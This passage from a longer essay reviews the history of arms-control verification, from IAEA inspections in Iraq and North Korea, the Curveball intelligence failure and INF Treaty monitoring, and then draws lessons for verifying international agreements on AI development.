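After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made it accept inspections in April 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors could go anywhere without warning, question anyone and demand any document. In its first nuclear declaration under the new rules, which was one page long, Iraq stated that it had no nuclear programme, although the IAEA had been inspecting its nuclear programme for years.

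Several unrelated clues pointed to Tarmiya. During the Gulf War, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the site's largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The first inspectors photographed the site in May 1991 but thought it was a chemical plant. In Vienna, an American who had worked on the US enrichment programme during the Second World War sorted their pictures into two piles and explained that one showed a first stage of enrichment and the other a second. A defector who fled Iraq during the inspection said he had worked as an engineer on the same project. Aerial pictures also showed people repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects.

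The inspectors still needed to see the equipment. On 23 June, Iraqi officials kept them out of a military base where it seemed to be, and when they got in three days later, the base was empty. On 28 June they arrived without notice at another base, near Fallujah. The guards refused to let them search it but allowed some inspectors to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres round the base and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. The trucks were carrying parts of the magnets. Iraq then admitted that it had been enriching uranium, but still denied that it wanted a bomb.

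Iraq was moving its most incriminating papers from place to place, and in September someone inside the country revealed two of the locations while the papers were still there. A team of 45 inspectors searched the buildings and found calculations for a nuclear weapon. Iraqi forces kept the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave, and about 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna. The inspectors had had the right to enter the buildings for months, but they didn't know which ones to search until they got the tip, which would have been nearly useless without that right.

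Much of the later work was less dramatic. Inspectors recorded the serial number of each important machine and asked its manufacturer how many others had gone to Iraq. If the company had sold five and they had found only one, they went back and asked for the other four. They also compared each new Iraqi declaration with earlier ones and with what they had seen. One former inspector told PNNL that defectors were tremendously important but supplied only a limited part of what the IAEA learned.

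### What the Additional Protocol added

Iraq's military defeat gave inspectors the powers that exposed its programme, and few governments would accept such powers voluntarily. From 1993, the IAEA worked on a version that governments might accept. It could make some improvements under its existing powers, such as using satellite images and testing dust for traces of nuclear material. Others needed a new legal agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's governing board approved in May 1997.

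Under the older agreements, a state mainly reported its nuclear material and the facilities that held it. The Additional Protocol requires information about every stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to waste, and more detail about research plans and trade. Inspectors can therefore compare more statements. A state hiding an enrichment plant would also have to explain where its uranium had gone and why it had imported certain equipment.

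The Protocol also widens physical access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA can ask to visit a location outside the declared sites with at least 24 hours' notice. Some visits at declared nuclear facilities require only two hours' notice. A state can drive trucks out of a base within a day, as Iraq did at Fallujah in much less time, but it is harder to remove fine dust in that time from the walls and ventilation of a plant that has processed uranium.

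By March 2023, the Protocol was in force in 141 states, according to the IAEA's guide, *Additional Protocol*. States can still decline to join, and those that refuse may include the ones that most need watching. North Korea has never signed. The Protocol also gives inspectors much less access than they had in Iraq, and a former inspector complained to PNNL about press reports that describe it as "anytime, anywhere" access.

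### Two kinds of evidence against North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. That May, it declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. The plutonium supposedly came from a few damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors asked to wipe surfaces in the reprocessing plant with small cloths. The North Koreans agreed, though they had no obligation to, apparently because they didn't realise how much a laboratory could learn from the dust.

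Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains how the samples contradicted the declaration. One test worked as a clock. Some of the plutonium in used fuel is plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so it starts to build up again from zero. If t is the number of years since separation, and the americium's own much slower decay is ignored, the ratio of the two is

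americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485t) − 1

By 1992, plutonium that North Korea had separated in 1989 should have contained about 16 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, compared with about 10 for plutonium separated in 1990 and about 5 for plutonium separated in 1991. The samples indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had reprocessed fuel more often than it said.

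A second test compared the declared plutonium with the declared waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. If the plutonium and the traces of it left in the waste had come from the same rods, their shares of plutonium-240 would have matched, but they didn't. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they were like two gloves that didn't match (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be other, undeclared plutonium and waste.

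North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought this kind of explanation might account for a few of the differences, but not for the samples from the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the finished plutonium. The laboratories couldn't tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. It might be a few tens of grams if it came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms if North Korea had taken more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

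Satellite images suggested where to look. Early American pictures showed a two-storey building near the reprocessing plant, with trenches between them that might have held pipes, and later ones showed earth covering the lower storey. Two IAEA officials who visited in September 1992, before seeing these pictures, found an ordinary one-storey building with military equipment inside. Other pictures showed an outdoor site with the round and square holes typical of Soviet-designed nuclear waste stores, much like one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Someone later buried the site and planted trees and shrubs on top.

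Waste was a good target for inspectors because it is bulky. A few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but Blix said separating each kilogram would leave about 200 cubic metres of waste. North Korea could have hidden the plutonium in almost any building, but it needed a proper store for the waste.

The samples and the satellite images supported each other and were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Neither a mistake in measuring the americium in the plutonium dust nor landscaping that hid a storey of a building could have distorted both kinds of evidence. The images came from the United States, North Korea's enemy, and North Korea objected that the inspectors were trying to confirm the results of espionage. The samples were harder to dismiss in this way because the IAEA's own inspectors had collected them and laboratories in several countries had analysed them.

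North Korea refused to let anyone take samples at the two waste sites. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection, the first time it had used this power against an undeclared site. North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board declared it in breach and referred the matter to the Security Council.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but the dispute continued. In May 1994 it began unloading the Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors wanted a few hundred rods from known positions, because their composition would show whether the fuel had been in the reactor since 1986. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the reactor a rod had come from. It unloaded the fuel faster than expected, reportedly with a machine that Western intelligence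 hadn't known about, and by 2 June inspectors could no longer get the evidence they needed.

The United States began to seek sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. Former president Jimmy Carter then travelled to North Korea, which agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear programme. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October, putting off the question of the missing plutonium for years. In 1998 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that North Korea still wouldn't let the IAEA monitor tanks of liquid waste that might hold evidence about the plutonium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The checks had detected the problem within months of the first inspection, but the response left North Korea with the plutonium.

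### A hundred reports from one man

After missing so much in 1991, intelligence agencies were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. Inspectors left in 1998, and from early 2000 American agencies received reports that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, supplied about 100 of these reports to a foreign intelligence service, which passed them to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but wouldn't let Americans question him.

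In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They had previously said only that it could have them. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources, who were Curveball and three others who had each provided a single report. The agencies had identified one of the three as a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Another took back his story in 2003.

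The number of reports made the evidence look much stronger than it was. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the factories exist, and that each report is ten times as likely if they do as if they don't. One report raises the probability to 53%, two independent reports raise it to 92% and four raise it to 99.9%. But if three of the four are worthless, the probability should stay at 53%, and 100 reports from the same man shouldn't raise it much further. In North Korea, an analyst would have had good reason to treat the laboratory results and the satellite images as separate evidence.

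Satellite images contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the path he said the trucks used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. UN inspectors had also searched for mobile factories for years without finding any. In a memorandum, the CIA interpreted this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. Iraq's earlier deceptions made concealment plausible, but this reasoning meant that no failed search could lower suspicion.

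There were also doubts about Curveball himself. In autumn 2002, an officer of the foreign intelligence service that handled him told a senior CIA official privately that he might be a fabricator, and warned that the service would deny this if asked officially. The CIA official didn't think the warning was very important, because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. Overconfidence in several checks can weaken each one in this way, as Sagan feared with guards. In December, CIA staff argued about Curveball's reliability, and the analyst who trusted him prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 without knowing about these doubts.

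The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month. Investigators found no mobile weapons factories, and concluded that two captured trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the official US inquiry said the agencies had misjudged Iraq's biological weapons mainly because they relied on him. He had influenced their conclusions even on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge.

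The nuclear inspectors came much closer to the truth. By the late 1990s, they had what they called a coherent picture of Iraq's past programme, and according to a document reproduced by the Acronym Institute, no key nuclear disarmament issues were outstanding in December 1998. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2014) writes that inspections and sanctions had reduced the nuclear programme to nothing, but that the US and British governments didn't recognise this until after 2003. This is a serious problem for a prover that has stopped cheating, because it gains little from being honest if the verifier won't believe the results.

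### Factory gates, X-rays and satellites

Inspectors had a simpler task under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so inspectors didn't have to decide whether a missile was for peaceful purposes.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, which they then updated every six months. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the numbers and watched as each side burned, crushed or blew up its missiles. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692. Each side could also inspect former missile sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times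 a year by the end, which allowed up to 185 inspections over 13 years.

New production was harder to check because the Soviet Union was still allowed to make the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and watched everything that left. They X-rayed missile canisters to measure the contents and could have up to eight canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a rocket factory in Utah.

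Satellites covered the rest of the country. For the first few years, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of SS-25 shelters and bring the missiles outside so that satellites could photograph them.

| Check | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of lists | Number, type and location of declared missiles | Anything left off the list |
| Witnessed destruction | That declared missiles no longer existed | Missiles that a side kept back |
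| Short-notice inspections | Whether banned missiles had returned to declared sites | Undeclared sites |
| Inspectors at a factory gate | Every missile leaving that factory | Production elsewhere |
| Satellites | Bases, launchers and test sites across the country | Objects under a roof |

The INF Treaty's combination of checks had at least one gap. In 1990, East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, a type of missile that the Soviet Union was destroying under the treaty. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. The Soviet Union said that it had handed them over before signing the treaty and so did not have to list them. Counting the missiles on Soviet bases more carefully would not have found them, because they were in other countries.

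### The missile that ended the treaty

The INF Treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, which stopped on 31 May 2001. The ban continued, but each side then relied on satellites and other intelligence.

According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. The treaty allowed either side to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018, the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said Russia had used this exception to test the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, and had then tested it from a mobile launcher at ranges under 500 kilometres. Either set of tests alone might have looked legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

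The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014, but gave few details, partly to protect its sources. It didn't name the missile until late 2017. Russia denied the charge and said that the missile's range was only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister, but American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its container. Russia also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

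Extending the old inspections would probably not have detected the 9M729. The Americans at Votkinsk monitored a ballistic missile factory, while the bureau that designed the new cruise missile was in Yekaterinburg. Short-notice visits covered only sites on the treaty's lists. Useful inspections would have had to include cruise missile factories and let inspectors measure the missile's fuel tank, which would have given a much better estimate of its range. Visits to the launchers in Romania might also have answered Russia's complaint about them.

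Better checks would have been less likely to change what Russia wanted. In 2007, President Vladimir Putin told American ministers that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty if neighbouring countries went on developing such missiles. In the earlier formula, V, the value Russia placed on the treaty, was probably negative. Being caught also did Russia little harm, since it kept the missile and went on deploying it for years after the American accusation.

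Suppose Russia valued the missile at 50, being caught at −20 and obeying the treaty at −10. If Russia could keep the missile after being caught, cheating would be worth 30 to it even if detection was certain, so no number of checks could have deterred it. If being caught had meant giving up the missile, a detection probability above 60/70, or about 86%, would have been enough. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the treaty needed a penalty for cheating more than it needed additional sensors.

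More checks could still have affected how Russia pursued the missile. Russia could legally have left the treaty with six months' notice, but by cheating it kept the United States bound while it developed the weapon. If it had expected inspectors to find the missile early, it might have left openly, perhaps years sooner. The United States could then have responded sooner, and its allies would have had less reason to argue over secret evidence. The treaty might not have lasted longer, since China was free to build the kinds of missiles the treaty banned and some American officials also wanted to leave.

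### How chips differ from uranium and missiles

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws a fairly hopeful conclusion from this record. Baker, who later led the six-layer proposal, finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear systems, including safeguards with the Additional Protocol and the checks under the INF Treaty, although weaker earlier systems did fail. However, there are few known attempts at serious violations. If a system had faced five and caught them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of catching all five. The record also excludes any violations that nobody has discovered.

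Baker also notes that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before allowing them on long-range ones, which mattered more to both. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand quickly when they want to. This seems sensible, but the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and there may not be that much time with AI. Governments should set out in the first AI agreement how inspectors could gain more access after a failure.

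*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with information from elsewhere, such as news articles and other governments. Krawec thinks AI verifiers should do the same.

The easiest tool to copy would be a public database of news, research papers, shipping records and other open information about AI, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reports by companies as moderately feasible. Full inventories of the hardware in each data centre would be the hardest, because they would need an official body with the power to demand them. The easier tools reveal less about a secret project. Much of the open information about AI also comes from the companies themselves, so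 a news story that agrees with a company's report may only be repeating it. Each entry in the database should therefore record where the claim began. Similar records might have exposed how much the case against Iraq relied on Curveball.

Inspectors could live beside the few factories that make the best chips, as they did at the Votkinsk missile plant. At Votkinsk they could identify an illegal missile by X-ray, but they couldn't tell how anyone would use chips by counting them at the factory gate.

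Inspectors can find uranium and plutonium dust years later, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model has no such residue, and the prover can erase its memory within hours. Because the evidence would disappear even faster than it did from the Yongbyon reactor, an AI verifier needs hashes or other records made during the work. The verifier can then replay the computation to check it, which is an advantage over nuclear inspectors, who could not run the Yongbyon reactor again from 1986 to see how much plutonium it made.

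Removing a violation is much harder with AI. American inspectors could watch a crew destroy an SS-20 missile and cross it off the list, but inspectors who watched someone delete a model's weights would have no way to know whether another copy existed. Once a model has been trained, inspectors might have to keep checking for years that nobody is running it on a large scale.
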